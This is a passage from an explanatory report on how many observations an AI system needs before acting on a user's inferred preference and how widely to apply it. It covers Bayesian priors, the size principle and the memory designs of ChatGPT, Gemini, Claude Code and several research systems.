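The best source for the 10% prior is usually data on other people. Arcanjo and colleagues measured how much such data helps on seven sets of choices, covering travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Most of the sets came from surveys, and one recorded real trips in London. For each set, they tried to predict the choices of 100 people who were new to the system.

In the Swiss survey, travellers chose between the train, the car and a proposed high-speed underground line. With an uninformed prior and no observed choices from the traveller, the system predicted 25.8% of choices correctly. This was worse than random guessing because that prior tends to favour options with extreme prices or journey times. With a prior fitted to other travellers' choices, accuracy was 68.5%. Adding facts about the individual, such as age, income and the purpose of the trip, raised it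 only to 70.3%, so nearly all the improvement came from knowing how people in general choose. Personal facts were more useful for the London trips, where they raised accuracy from 71.1% to 78.3%.

A new product has no earlier users to learn from, so the team also tried a language model's guesses as the prior. Given the same personal facts, these guesses reached 62.5% accuracy on the Swiss data. On a score that penalises confident mistakes, they matched a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset. Their accuracy advantage over an uninformed prior often faded fast, and in three of the seven datasets it disappeared after a single observed choice. A prior therefore matters most when the system has almost no evidence about the user, as when the chatbot has seen only one question about an egg.

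Data on other users can also correct the likelihood ratio, which is a numerical version of Kelley's consensus test. The ratio of 3 came from assuming that people without the preference ask for brevity on 30% of occasions. If they do so 80% of the time when cooking, a request at the stove has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and is almost no evidence of the preference.

Other people's preferences can also make a single answer more informative, because preferences tend to occur together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who rejects a conversational tone. The paper's system infers that she probably wants formal definitions and asks about those next. It learns which preferences occur together from complete profiles of earlier users, then applies Bayes' rule after each answer to update its estimates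 of the preferences it hasn't asked about.

The researchers scored replies on a scale from 0, for those written with no knowledge of the user's preferences, to 100, for those written with complete knowledge. Replies that assumed the average user's preferences, without asking any questions, scored between 72 and 82 across four kinds of reasoning problem. Asking five questions raised this to between 77 and 87. When the researchers removed the learned links between preferences, asking more questions improved only very slowly on assuming the average user's preferences. All the users were simulated, and the system knew in advance which 15 criteria might matter for a problem.

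### Why ten answers can sometimes be enough

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use other people's data to reduce how much the system must learn about each new user. They work with reward models, which score replies by how much someone would like them. Training a separate one for each person typically takes thousands of comparisons. Their method, PReF, instead assumes that everyone's taste is a weighted mix of a few shared ingredients, such as a liking for concise or for formal replies:

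user's score for a reply = weight 1 × ingredient 1 + weight 2 × ingredient 2 + …

The system learns the components of preference from many earlier users, so for a new user it only has to estimate the weight of each one. In one test, using more than about six components brought little improvement. Estimating about six weights takes far fewer answers than learning a user's preferences from scratch.

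On simulated users, PReF scored 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. The paper describes this score inconsistently, in one place as how well the system separated preferred replies from rejected ones and in another as the share of contests its replies won. On either reading, the gains shrank, from six points for the second five answers to two points for the next ten.

The researchers then tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two replies to 30 prompts. PReF learned from the first 15 choices. In the last 15, the volunteers chose between a personalised reply and GPT-4o's standard one, without knowing that the purpose had changed. They preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The whole interval is above the 50% expected by chance, though it is wide.

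Fifteen of these answers provide more information than fifteen stray requests in a chatbot's log, for two reasons. PReF chooses each pair of replies to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible, and in one comparison it needed 15 answers to match what randomly chosen pairs achieved with more than 40. The user also sees both options, so each answer records exactly which reply she rejected.

Results with other methods and data are less encouraging. The method in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also represents each person as a mix of shared features, but it needs a few dozen ranked pairs from a new user. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people compared replies from language models. It contained 1,287 users with an average of six conversations each, only half of which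 were available for learning. For new users, the best personalised method predicted 65.2% of choices, compared with 64.2% for a single model for everyone. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons from each new user, the corresponding figures were 69.6% and 67.8%.

Part of the gap between these results and PReF's probably comes from the simulated users. Each one in the 77–85% test had two traits, drawn from a list of seven pairs of opposites such as verbose or concise. Real people have more complicated preferences, and a few answers may not reveal much about them even when the system has thousands of others for comparison.

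### Users who are unlike the others

A population prior helps on average by making a system slower to infer unusual preferences. If one user in ten wants short answers and a wrong guess does twice as much harm as a right guess does good, a user who wants them has to ask three times before the assistant should act on that preference. If only one user in 100 wants them, that user has to ask five times. Both calculations are correct, but they always leave users with rare preferences to repeat themselves.

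They may fare worse than that in practice. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared how well reward models predict the choices of users with common and uncommon preferences. The minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among the others. The models had to pick the preferred reply from two, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
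|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 87.9% | 56.7% |
| VPL, which infers a hidden profile for each user | 86.7% | 50.3% |
| GPO, which learns from users' earlier choices | 88.8% | 34.0% |
| PAFO | 91.1% | 75.0% |

The two established personalisation methods, VPL and GPO, did worse for the minority than no personalisation. GPO was right about these users 34% of the time, which suggests that it was applying the majority's taste to people who wanted the opposite. Zhao's team had adapted the data to make it unbalanced, so the figures show a possible failure without measuring how common it is. The team's own method, which trains specialist models for each group and then combines them into one, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

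The PRISM results also support this, but less conclusively. For the tenth of users it predicted worst, the method by Cai and colleagues predicted only about 38% of choices correctly, which is below chance. Some of that is bound to be luck, because each person supplied so few test conversations that a few people would score badly under any method.

A system could avoid the majority's influence by learning about each person separately. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) found that separate models preserved minority preferences, while a personalised model that shared data between users did so only partly. But separate models can't draw on other users' data, which is what made few-shot learning possible. Shenfeld and colleagues found that PReF needed about 25 times less data than a model built for one user alone. For someone with unusual tastes, a system that shares data learns quickly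 but may learn the wrong preferences, while a separate model needs far more of her time.

### What fixes the number

No universal number of observations makes a preference safe to act on. In the yes-or-no model, the number for a given case is the smallest n for which:

(likelihood ratio)ⁿ > (cost ÷ benefit) × (prior odds against the preference)

For the cook, the right-hand side is 2 × 9 = 18. Two requests give 3² = 9 and three give 3³ = 27, so three requests are needed. Each row below changes only one assumption.

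| Assumption | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| Prior of 10%, likelihood ratio of 3, mistake costs twice what a success gains | 3 |
| Half of all users have the preference | 1 |
| One user in 100 has it | 5 |
| A mistake costs six times what a success gains | 4 |
| A mistake costs 20 times what a success gains | 5 |
| The user says "always" (likelihood ratio of 100) | 1 |
| People without the preference ask on 80% of such occasions | 25 |
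| All the requests come from one session, with a correlation of 0.5 | No number is enough |

Moderate changes to the prior or to the harm of a mistake alter the number of requests needed by only one or two, because each request multiplies the odds by three. For example, a designer needs four requests whether a mistake does four or six times as much harm as a success does good. The likelihood ratio and the correlation between requests matter far more, so a designer with limited time should measure those first. The ratio depends on how often people without the preference would have done the same thing, and the correlation depends on whether the occasions were separate.

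## How far beyond the observed cases should a preference apply?

A handful of requests on separate occasions can make it nearly certain that a user wants brevity in some cases without showing how widely that preference applies. Suppose an architect asks an assistant to draft a short email to a client. She may want brevity in emails to clients, in all her email, or in everything she writes, including planning reports. Her request fits all three scopes because each one includes the one before it.

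Children face the same difficulty when they learn words. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) describe a child who hears an adult say "dog" as Max, a Dalmatian, runs past. The word could apply to Dalmatians, dogs or all animals, because Max is an example of each. Adults rarely list what "dog" doesn't cover, yet two- and three-year-olds are remarkably good at working out such words from a few examples. Xu and Tenenbaum explain this by modeling the child's guess as a probability calculation, and the same calculation works for an assistant's guess about how far a preference applies.

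### Why more client emails support a narrower rule

The calculation relies on the size principle, which Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, credit to Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths (2001). If examples come at random from the true scope, the likelihood of each one is:

1 ÷ size of the scope

A larger scope spreads its probability over more cases, so any particular case is less likely.

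Suppose the architect writes 100 documents a month, of which 30 are emails, and ten of those emails go to clients. The three scopes then contain 10, 30 and 100 documents. Suppose also that she wants brevity in one of these scopes, and that each is equally probable at the start. Her first request concerns a client email, which has a likelihood of 1/10 under the narrowest scope, 1/30 under the middle one and 1/100 under the broadest. By Bayes' rule, each scope's probability is its likelihood divided by the total, 0.143, so the narrowest scope gets 0.1/0.143, or 70%. For several requests, the likelihood under each scope is the product of the likelihoods of the individual requests.

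| Requests, all for client emails | Client emails only | All email | All writing | Chance that she wants a short email to a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 70% | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% | 4% |

The last column is the sum for the two scopes that include colleagues, so the assistant can estimate what she wants in a new case without first deciding which scope is right.

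The result is easier to see by comparing how likely three client emails in a row would be under each preference. If she wanted brevity in everything she writes, only one in ten of her requests for it would concern a client email, so the chance of three in a row would be 1 in 1,000. If she wanted it in all her email, one in three would, and the chance would be 1 in 27. If she wanted it only for clients, every request would concern a client, so three in a row would be certain.

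More examples of one kind support a narrower rule. If an architect asks for brevity in three client emails rather than one, it is more likely that she prefers it in client emails and less likely that she wants it anywhere else. Designers who widen a preference as such examples accumulate are therefore making a mistake. This reasoning holds only if the requests come from separate occasions.

People seem to generalise in roughly this way. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, thought it far from settled whether the size principle should be called a law, so they devised a more direct test and applied it to varied datasets. The results supported the principle across these datasets, but the data covered meaning and perception, so they don't necessarily show how far people's own preferences extend.

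### If she has only written to clients

The calculation assumes that the assistant would have seen requests about other documents if the architect had wanted those short too. If she has only used it for client emails, it could not have seen any such requests. Each client email is then equally likely under all three scopes, so the probabilities stay at their prior values of 33% each, whether the assistant has seen three emails or 300.

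Hayes and colleagues tested whether people notice this difference. They told 225 online participants that a robot was collecting rocks, some of which contained a substance called plaxium. They told one group that the robot's claw was too small to pick up large rocks, and the other that the robot collected the first rocks that tested positive for plaxium, whatever their size. Both groups then saw the same small rocks, all containing plaxium, and rated how likely larger rocks were to contain it too.

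After two rocks, the groups gave similar ratings. After six, and even more clearly after 12, the second group thought large rocks less likely to contain plaxium than the first group did. This was reasonable, because a robot that tests rocks of every size and finds plaxium only in small ones has evidence about large ones, while a robot whose claw can hold only small rocks does not. An assistant that the architect opens only for client emails is like the robot with the small claw, because it sees only one kind of writing.

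Counterexamples help even when the original sample was restricted. In another experiment, Hayes and colleagues showed students 20 small birds that all had an invented blood type. Some students also saw five other animals without it. When the experimenters said they had sampled only small birds, the counterexamples made students much less willing to infer that other species had the blood type. When they said they had sampled from all animals with that blood type, the counterexamples made no clear difference, presumably because those students had already noticed that every animal in the sample was a small bird. For the assistant, a counterexample might be a planning report that the architect asks it to lengthen.

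Most users fall between these extremes. Suppose that 90 of the 100 documents the architect writes with the assistant are client emails, five are other emails and five are reports. A scope's size is the number of documents in it that the assistant gets to see, so the sizes are now 90 for client emails, 95 for all emails and 100 for all documents. Three requests about client emails raise the probability of the narrowest scope from 33% to only 39%, and it takes about 60 to reach the 96% that three produced before. People follow this reasoning less exactly. When Hayes and colleagues told participants that large rocks were rare, the participants became more willing to believe that large rocks contained plaxium. But the theory predicted that rarity would matter mostly when the robot tested rocks of every size, and an experiment with 789 people found no clear sign of this difference.

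An assistant that gets this assumption wrong can abandon a sensible prior. Suppose the architect changes "color" to "colour" in a client email. People who want British spelling usually want it everywhere, so the assistant's designer might give a 95% prior to all writing, 3% to all email and 2% to client emails. If the architect has used the assistant only for client emails, her corrections should leave the 95% unchanged. If the assistant applies the size principle anyway, three such corrections cut it to about 4%, and the assistant writes her first planning report in American spelling.

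### Varied examples

A request from a different kind of situation can rule out narrow explanations that repeated requests from the same situation cannot. If the architect asks for a short email to a colleague, a preference limited to client emails no longer explains all her requests. If she asks for a short planning report, a preference limited to email doesn't explain them all either.

One request about an email to a colleague shouldn't settle whether the preference covers all email. The user may have wanted that email short only because she was late for a train. Suppose that one request in 20 is a one-off that could concern any document. After three requests about client emails and one about an email to a colleague, the probability that the preference covers all email is 71%, compared with 99% if one-offs are ignored. A second request about an email to a colleague, on another day, raises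 it to 99% even allowing for one-offs. Two requests about emails to colleagues can therefore widen the scope more than any number of further requests about client emails.

Interpreting varied examples also depends much less on knowing how they were selected. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) work through a case in which dogs and wolves both produce a certain substance. The learner considers several groups of mammals that might produce it, and three fit: canines, placental mammals and all mammals. If someone picked dogs and wolves from a list of animals that produce the substance, the probability that canines are the right group is over 99%, because there are only about 36 species of canine and about 5,000 of mammal. If someone picked the two animals at random and then checked them, the three groups remain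 equally probable. But if the two animals are dogs and koalas, only "all mammals" fits, however they were picked.

The researchers then gave 184 people arguments of this kind about invented biological properties. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the broad conclusion at 5.08 on average after varied examples and 4.48 after similar ones. Variety made less difference when participants believed the examples were random, as the calculation predicts. Even among those who believed someone had chosen the examples to be helpful, about 30% paid little or no attention to variety.

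An assistant seldom knows why it has seen mostly client emails. The architect may prefer to write her reports by hand, or her firm may have bought the assistant for the client team. The reason matters less when the assistant has examples from several kinds of writing.

The observations also have to vary in the right way. Emails to five clients in five cities give no evidence of what the user prefers in emails to colleagues. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that "dog" could logically mean all spotted things, or all dogs except Labradors, so a learner needs some idea of which meanings are plausible before examples can help much. Similarly, the designer of an assistant has to supply a list of scopes that people's preferences tend to have. If "writing that commits the firm to a price" is missing from the list, the assistant can't infer that a preference has that scope.

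### When a reason carries over

A stated reason can extend a preference to cases that nobody has seen yet. If the architect says "keep it short, he'll be reading it on his phone", the assistant has grounds to write a short message to a builder on a site, even though the builder isn't a client, and a longer email to a client who prints everything out. None of the three nested scopes could include the builder while excluding that client. *Towards Natural Personalization* found that models seldom use reasons this way without a reminder.

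Now suppose she says "keep it short, I'm on my phone". Here the phone is hers, not the client's, so the reason no longer applies once she is back at her desk, even for another email to the same client. An assistant might still take it as a reason for brevity in all her email, because it doesn't mention the recipient and so looks at least as general as the earlier one.

| What she says | Another client email, written at her desk | An email to a builder on site, written at her desk | A planning report |
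|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it short." | Probably short | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Keep it short, he'll be reading it on his phone." | Short if this client reads on a phone | Short if the builder does | No reason to shorten it |
| "Keep it short, I'm on my phone." | No reason to shorten it | No reason to shorten it | Only if she is writing it on her phone |
| "Keep all my emails short." | Short | Short | Unclear |

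To check whether a reason covers a new case, the assistant can ask whether the circumstance behind it still applies. The client's phone matters whenever he reads email on it, but the architect's matters only while she is using it. Even then, the reason doesn't settle whether her preference for brevity extends beyond drafts. She might want short drafts because long ones are hard to read on a small screen, in which case the assistant's other replies should be short too. If she wants them because long drafts are hard to correct with her thumbs, the other replies needn't be short.

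Without the reason, the size principle would have made the inference worse. If the architect emails clients from her phone while visiting sites, her first three requests could all concern those emails. The calculation would then give 96% to "client emails only", because the scopes it compared did not include "anything I write on my phone".

### What the user says about scope

A user can settle in one sentence how far a preference applies, which might take weeks to infer from examples. "Keep all my emails short" rules out the narrowest scope. But the wording can still leave some of the scope unclear. "Always keep these short" strongly suggests that the preference should last, but "these" could mean emails to this client, emails to clients or emails in general. And "keep all my emails short" doesn't show that the user wants long reports, since she may not have been thinking about reports.

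A broad statement doesn't rule out exceptions either. The economist Amartya Sen calls a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use this distinction in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* to argue that many, perhaps most, of the judgements people make when comparing two replies are not basic, because some further fact could reverse them. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. The architect who wants all her emails short probably hasn't considered an email explaining to a client why the foundations will cost twice the estimate.

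Exceptions like this often apply across several kinds of document. Lu and colleagues built their test cases by changing who the user was with, the occasion, the time and resources available, who would benefit, the user's role, and the user's physical or emotional state. A scope worded only in terms of clients and email leaves out most of these. The assistant should therefore treat the user's words as an outer limit on where the preference applies, and still consider the situation within that limit.

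### Starting narrow or starting broad

After a single request, the assistant has no varied examples and often no stated reason, so it needs a starting rule. A narrow rule would cover only client emails. If the architect wants everything short, she will have to repeat herself when she writes to a colleague, and again when she writes a report. That is tiresome, but she will need only a few requests for each kind of writing, however much she writes.

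A broad rule would shorten every document, so if she wanted brevity only for clients, it could wrongly shorten 90 of her next 100. She may notice the problem in the first one and correct it with a single sentence. But if the assistant drops a paragraph on drainage from a planning report, she may not find out until the planning office tells her. The harm from starting with a broad rule grows with every document until someone notices.

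A narrow rule also helps show how far the preference extends. The architect's silence is informative only while the assistant still writes to colleagues at normal length. If she then asks for something shorter, the assistant gains an example from a new setting.

Storing a broad preference and relying on the model to hold back where it doesn't fit is risky, because current models are poor at this. Lu and colleagues tested eight models on pairs of situations where a remembered preference suited only one of the two. The models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs scored.

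Starting with a broad rule makes the most sense for preferences that seldom vary, such as British spelling. With a narrow rule, the architect would have to correct "color" once for clients, once for colleagues and once for reports. Starting broad also makes sense when failing to apply a preference does more harm than applying it needlessly, as with a peanut allergy that she mentions while booking a client lunch.

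Narrow rules have a less obvious cost as well, which is that the assistant must recognise the situations they describe. Pitis and colleagues show that the error in predicting how much someone prefers one reply to another is never more than the sum of two parts:

error ≤ error if the context were known + error from assuming the wrong context

With "short writing", the assistant has no context to identify, but its predictions will be bad wherever she wants detail. With "short emails to clients about routine progress", its predictions should be good if it can tell a routine email from the email about the foundations. Pitis and colleagues suspected a smooth trade-off between how easily a model can identify the context and how well it can predict preferences within it, and they found some support for this. Models predicted preferences best when given a specific criterion for the case, less well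 with a scenario, and least well with one profile for everything. They could still infer a useful profile from as few as 16 to 32 choices. The researchers used models from 2024 and generated much of the data with GPT-4 Turbo, so the order of these results is more informative than their size.

The assistant can estimate the probability that a preference covers a new case and compare it with the threshold for acting, so it doesn't need one starting rule for every preference. After one request about a client email, there is a 30% chance that the architect wants a short email to a colleague and a 7% chance that she wants a short report. If a mistake does twice as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 67%, and the assistant should shorten neither. For a rough first draft that she will rewrite anyway, a mistake might do only a tenth as much harm as a success does good. The threshold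 is then 9%, and the assistant can shorten the email but should not shorten the report.

Under the same rule, one correction to British spelling in a client email is enough for the assistant to use it everywhere, whereas one request for brevity applies only to client emails. After that one correction, the chance that she also wants British spelling in a report is 76% if the assistant has seen all kinds of her writing and 95% if it has seen only client emails. Both are above the stricter threshold.

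## How do current systems decide what to remember?

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Code rely on a language model to judge what is worth remembering, and their makers' documentation gives no minimum number of observations for a preference. Some research systems are more explicit, scoring the evidence behind each inference or treating a preference as lasting only once it has recurred in separate months.

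### ChatGPT: from notes to a running summary

ChatGPT's first memory feature, saved memories, wrote notes only during a conversation. According to OpenAI, it relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A system that relies on such cues rarely over-generalises, because the user has usually chosen what it should keep, but it misses most of what the user would have liked it to keep. OpenAI compares using saved memories to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

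In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which picks out what to remember from a user's past chats without being asked. At first this only supplemented the saved notes. The version that OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026 uses dreaming to build the whole memory from many conversations and revise it as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

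A process that reads many chats together could do much of what the calculations above require. It could count separate evenings instead of separate messages, and account for the mornings when the cook asked about eggs and didn't mention length. OpenAI has not published whether dreaming does either, or how many consistent chats it requires before recording a preference.

OpenAI says it tests whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows preferences and constraints, and keeps its memories current. To test the second goal, for example, it can check whether a user who once mentioned being vegetarian gets vegetarian suggestions when asking for help with meals. None of the three goals is to avoid claiming more than the chats support. ChatGPT could score well on all of them even if it stored "User prefers short answers" after one question about an egg.

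An OpenAI demonstration shows how hard it is for a user to judge the evidence behind an inferred preference. Asked to plan a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT ranks hawker centres (open-air food halls) last of five suggestions, citing the user's seating preferences. It also calls the user's need for air conditioning "unusually strict". Both judgements may be right, but the reply doesn't show whether ChatGPT inferred the strictness from one complaint about a hot hotel room or from several.

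Users can look at a memory summary, which OpenAI's help page describes as a high-level view that may omit details. "Sources" may also appear below a reply, with links to a past chat, a file or an email that contributed to it. A user can open a source to check an observation behind a preference, but the sources may not show every factor. Users can switch back to the older list of individual notes where the option is available.

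### Gemini: inferring at the moment of the question

Google's Personal Intelligence, a beta feature from January 2026, makes many of its inferences when the user asks a question. In an example from Venkatachary, a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini searches recent emails for the booking, then checks past restaurant reservations to infer what the user loves. It may also use photos, earlier chats, Search queries and YouTube history.

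Gemini need not store an inference made this way, so there is less saved information to become outdated. But without a stored entry, the user has nothing to find and delete, and Gemini can make the same mistake again. In one of Venkatachary's examples, a user tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

Google publishes no minimum of evidence for these inferences either, and the system's design makes it difficult to count the observations behind them. A user's emails and photos often exceed what Gemini 3 can read at once by orders of magnitude, so the system selects a small part of them, a step Google calls "context packing". A search for restaurant bookings will find where the user booked a table. It is less likely to find the evenings she stayed at home or the restaurants she never went back to, although those observations could count against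 a preference.

Google says Gemini aims not to make assumptions about sensitive matters such as health unless the user asks about them. This is the closest Google's account comes to a threshold, and it depends on the subject rather than the amount of evidence. It fits the cost-benefit rule, since a wrong guess about an illness does more harm than a wrong guess about a restaurant.

Users choose which apps to connect, and all are off by default. They may see the word "Personalizing" while Gemini works on a personal question.

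### Claude Code: a note on each correction

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes an automatic memory in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The memory is on by default, and Claude uses it to keep notes on the user's role and working preferences, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, the state of ongoing work, and where to find information outside the project. Claude decides what to save by whether it would be useful in a future conversation, which doesn't measure how much evidence supports it. A note that a developer hates a certain testing tool would be very useful if true, but it may rest on a single irritable remark.

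Anthropic does suggest a threshold for instructions that people write. Claude Code reads a file of these instructions alongside Claude's own notes, and Anthropic advises developers to add to the file when Claude "makes the same mistake a second time", or when they type the same correction as in the last session. It lists other occasions too, but these two are close to the advice that follows from the arithmetic, which is to wait for a repeat on a separate occasion. Anthropic publishes no such advice for the notes Claude writes itself.

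Claude Code is more cautious about scope, keeping a separate set of automatic notes for each code repository so that a correction in one project doesn't affect the developer's other projects. This is the narrow starting rule from the architect's emails, and it has the same drawback. Someone who wants British spelling in every project has to say so in each one or write it into a personal file that covers them all. Anthropic also lets people limit the instructions they write by hand to files whose names match a pattern.

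Of the three products, Claude Code makes its memory the easiest to inspect. The user sees messages such as "Saved 2 memories", and the notes are plain text files that anyone can open, edit or delete. Recent versions also record when Claude last wrote a note. But Claude Code deletes the transcripts of old sessions after a set period and keeps the memory files, so a saved correction can remain after the only record of what the developer was doing at the time is gone.

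| Design | What triggers storage or inference | Published minimum of evidence | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories (2024) | A strong cue in the conversation | None | A list of individual notes |
| ChatGPT, dreaming (2026 version) | A background process that reads across chats | None | A summary, and some sources below replies |
| Gemini, Personal Intelligence | A question that personal data could help to answer | None | A "Personalizing" indicator |
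| Claude Code, automatic memory | Claude's judgement that a note would help later | None | A message, and files the user can edit |

### General User Models: a score for every guess

A research system from 2025 shows what it would look like to attach evidence to each inference. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built software that watches what someone does on a computer and writes sentences about that person, which they call propositions. Each proposition comes with a score for how well the evidence supports it. One of their examples concerns the paper's lead author, who likes ice cream:

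1. The system records an observation. Here, screenshots show him switching between a draft paper and YouTube.
2. A language model explains the observation. He seems distracted by a video of an ice cream recipe.
3. The model turns this into a proposition, "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing."
4. The model gives the proposition a support score from 1 to 10.
5. The system searches its earlier propositions, and a model sorts the results into identical, similar and unrelated.
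6. If it finds related ones, the model rewrites old and new propositions together and scores the result again. The new score may be higher or lower.

The prompt for the support score instructs the model to be conservative. It includes a warning that an application may be on the screen without the user paying attention to it, and it reserves scores of 8 to 10 for direct evidence that the user is engaging with the content. This is a rough way to check for other explanations of the observation.

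In the example, the first proposition scored 6. A later one, that the user had messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, also scored 6. The system combined them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a score of 10, which it converts to 100% confidence. Two observations hardly justify certainty, even if they come from different settings. The user may have sent the recipes because the colleague asked for them.

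Every proposition also has a decay score, so that "User is eating ice cream" fades sooner than "User is Ph.D. student". The paper gives lasting facts a high decay score in one place, but its formula, as printed, makes propositions with high scores fade fastest. When new evidence reduces a proposition's confidence to zero, the system keeps the proposition but by default stops using it.

### How accurate were the guesses?

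Shaikh and colleagues tested the system on 18 people, most of them from a university, who each let it read their last 200 emails. Each participant then judged whether ten of its propositions, chosen to cover a range of confidence levels, were accurate. On average, they judged 76% accurate, including every proposition with a confidence score of 10.

The researchers also checked whether the confidence scores could be trusted. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct proposition as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. A perfect score is 0, and a system that gave every proposition a confidence of 50% would get 0.25.

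| Study | Judged accurate | Brier score | Brier score if confidence were always 50% | Brier score if confidence always matched average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, 18 participants | 76% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Screen activity, 5 participants | 79% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The paper describes its results as well calibrated, but the last two columns, which are simple arithmetic, make them look weaker. In the email study, the scores did only slightly better than assigning 76% confidence to every proposition. In the second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days, and its scores did no better than a constant 50%. The margin of error was 0.04, so they may not have been worse either.

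Most of the error came from scores that were too low. Participants accepted many propositions that had low confidence scores. This is probably because the prompt has the model rate the amount of evidence for a proposition, not how likely it is to be true. "P4 is an employee at this company" might rest on a single glimpse of an email signature and still almost certainly be right. The researchers prefer errors in this direction, since an overconfident system might treat a guess about what the user wants as fact. But an assistant that acts only on scores above 67% will ignore many sound preferences scored at 4 out of 10.

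In the email study, a version of the system that couldn't look up related earlier propositions was almost as accurate as the full system, at 73%, but its Brier score was 0.36 instead of 0.17 (lower is better). Looking up earlier evidence therefore barely improved accuracy, but it made the system's confidence scores much more reliable.

Many of the propositions behind these accuracy figures were facts about someone's job or current task, which are easier to get right than preferences, so the figures don't show that three in four inferred preferences were right. A participant could also accept that she "is annoyed by notifications from Academia.edu" without agreeing that she will still be annoyed next year, or that she dislikes notifications in general. Some errors came from giving too much weight to one hobby or a recent purchase. In one case the system inferred something about a participant's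 interests from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence.

The team also built an assistant, Gumbo, that uses these propositions to offer help before anyone asks for it. It decides whether to interrupt with a rule much like the one for acting on a preference, plus a cost for staying silent when help would have been welcome. In odds form, it interrupts when:

odds that the suggestion is useful > cost of a needless interruption ÷ (benefit of helping + cost of staying silent)

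A language model rates the benefit of a suggestion, the harm of an unwanted one and the harm of staying silent on a scale from 1 to 10, so the threshold is a guess, as is the probability. If all three ratings are equal, the threshold is odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. Without the harm of staying silent, it would be 50%. The rule let through too many suggestions because it was applied to each one separately, regardless of how many others the user had just seen, so the researchers had to add a limit of one a minute.

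### Requiring a habit to recur

*Remembering What Lasts, Adapting to What Changes* (Hou, 2026) sets a fixed rule, whereas Shaikh's team asks a model how strong the evidence is. Its recommender, MATE, predicts which film, beauty product or video someone will choose next. MATE keeps a long-term and a short-term memory for each user and determines how strongly each new choice should change them.

The short-term memory always takes in a new choice, and does so more strongly if the user has chosen similar things in the past seven days. The long-term memory ignores those seven days. It sorts the user's earlier history into calendar months and counts the months that contain something similar to the new choice. If there are fewer than two, or if the earliest match is less than 30 days old, the choice leaves no trace in the long-term memory. Otherwise its weight is:

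months with a similar choice ÷ all earlier months in which the user chose anything

MATE therefore needs at least three occasions to treat a taste as lasting: the new choice and matching choices in two earlier months. The cook in the first worked example also needed three, but Hou sets the number as an adjustable default and doesn't derive it from how much harm a mistake would do. Ten similar choices in one evening count the same as one, which keeps requests that share a cause from counting as separate evidence.

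Hou also proves a limit on how much chance matches can affect the long-term memory, assuming matches in different months are independent. Suppose a user has a year of history and each month has a 2% chance of containing an accidental match for some new choice. If MATE counted every match, the choice would get an average weight of 2%. Requiring matches in at least two months reduces this to at most 0.4%.

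Hou illustrates the rule with a real customer of Amazon's beauty section. She, or perhaps someone using her account, rated a bottle of nail polish thinner in October 2016, eight nail polishes on one day in November, and another polish in April 2018. The April 2018 polish got the maximum long-term weight because both earlier months contained similar products. The rule rightly counted the eight November polishes as one month. But the weight is the share of months on record that contain similar products, so this customer reached the maximum with only two months of history.

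The month boundaries can also make a short burst of viewing look like a lasting interest. Someone who watches golf videos on Saturday 31 January and Sunday 1 February has watched them in two calendar months. One more in the first week of March would make golf count as a lasting interest, even though the person returned to it only once after that weekend. The rule also can't filter out other causes that last as long as a taste would. The father with hundreds of golf photos would pass it easily, because his son played every summer.

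In tests on films, beauty products and short videos, Hou scored each method by how near the top of its list it placed the user's actual next choice, giving no credit below tenth place. MATE's scores were 7.0% to 13.2% higher, in relative terms, than those of the best rival method. The task is hard because each dataset had more than 10,000 items, and MATE put the right one in its top ten only 2.1% to 2.5% of the time.

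Giving every choice the same full weight in both memories lowered the score by 4.4% to 19.0%. This suggests that weighing the evidence helps, but the test removed the rules for both memories at once, so the contribution of the two-month rule alone is unknown. Keeping each memory's influence on recommendations fixed, instead of adjusting it to the user's recent activity, lowered the score by 32.5% to 56.3%, so for this recommender, choosing when to use a memory mattered more than choosing how strongly to write it.

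### Storing a correction with its conditions

A recommender has to wait for repeated clicks because users don't explain why they clicked. A correction is more informative because the user has seen what the system did and put it right, often in words.

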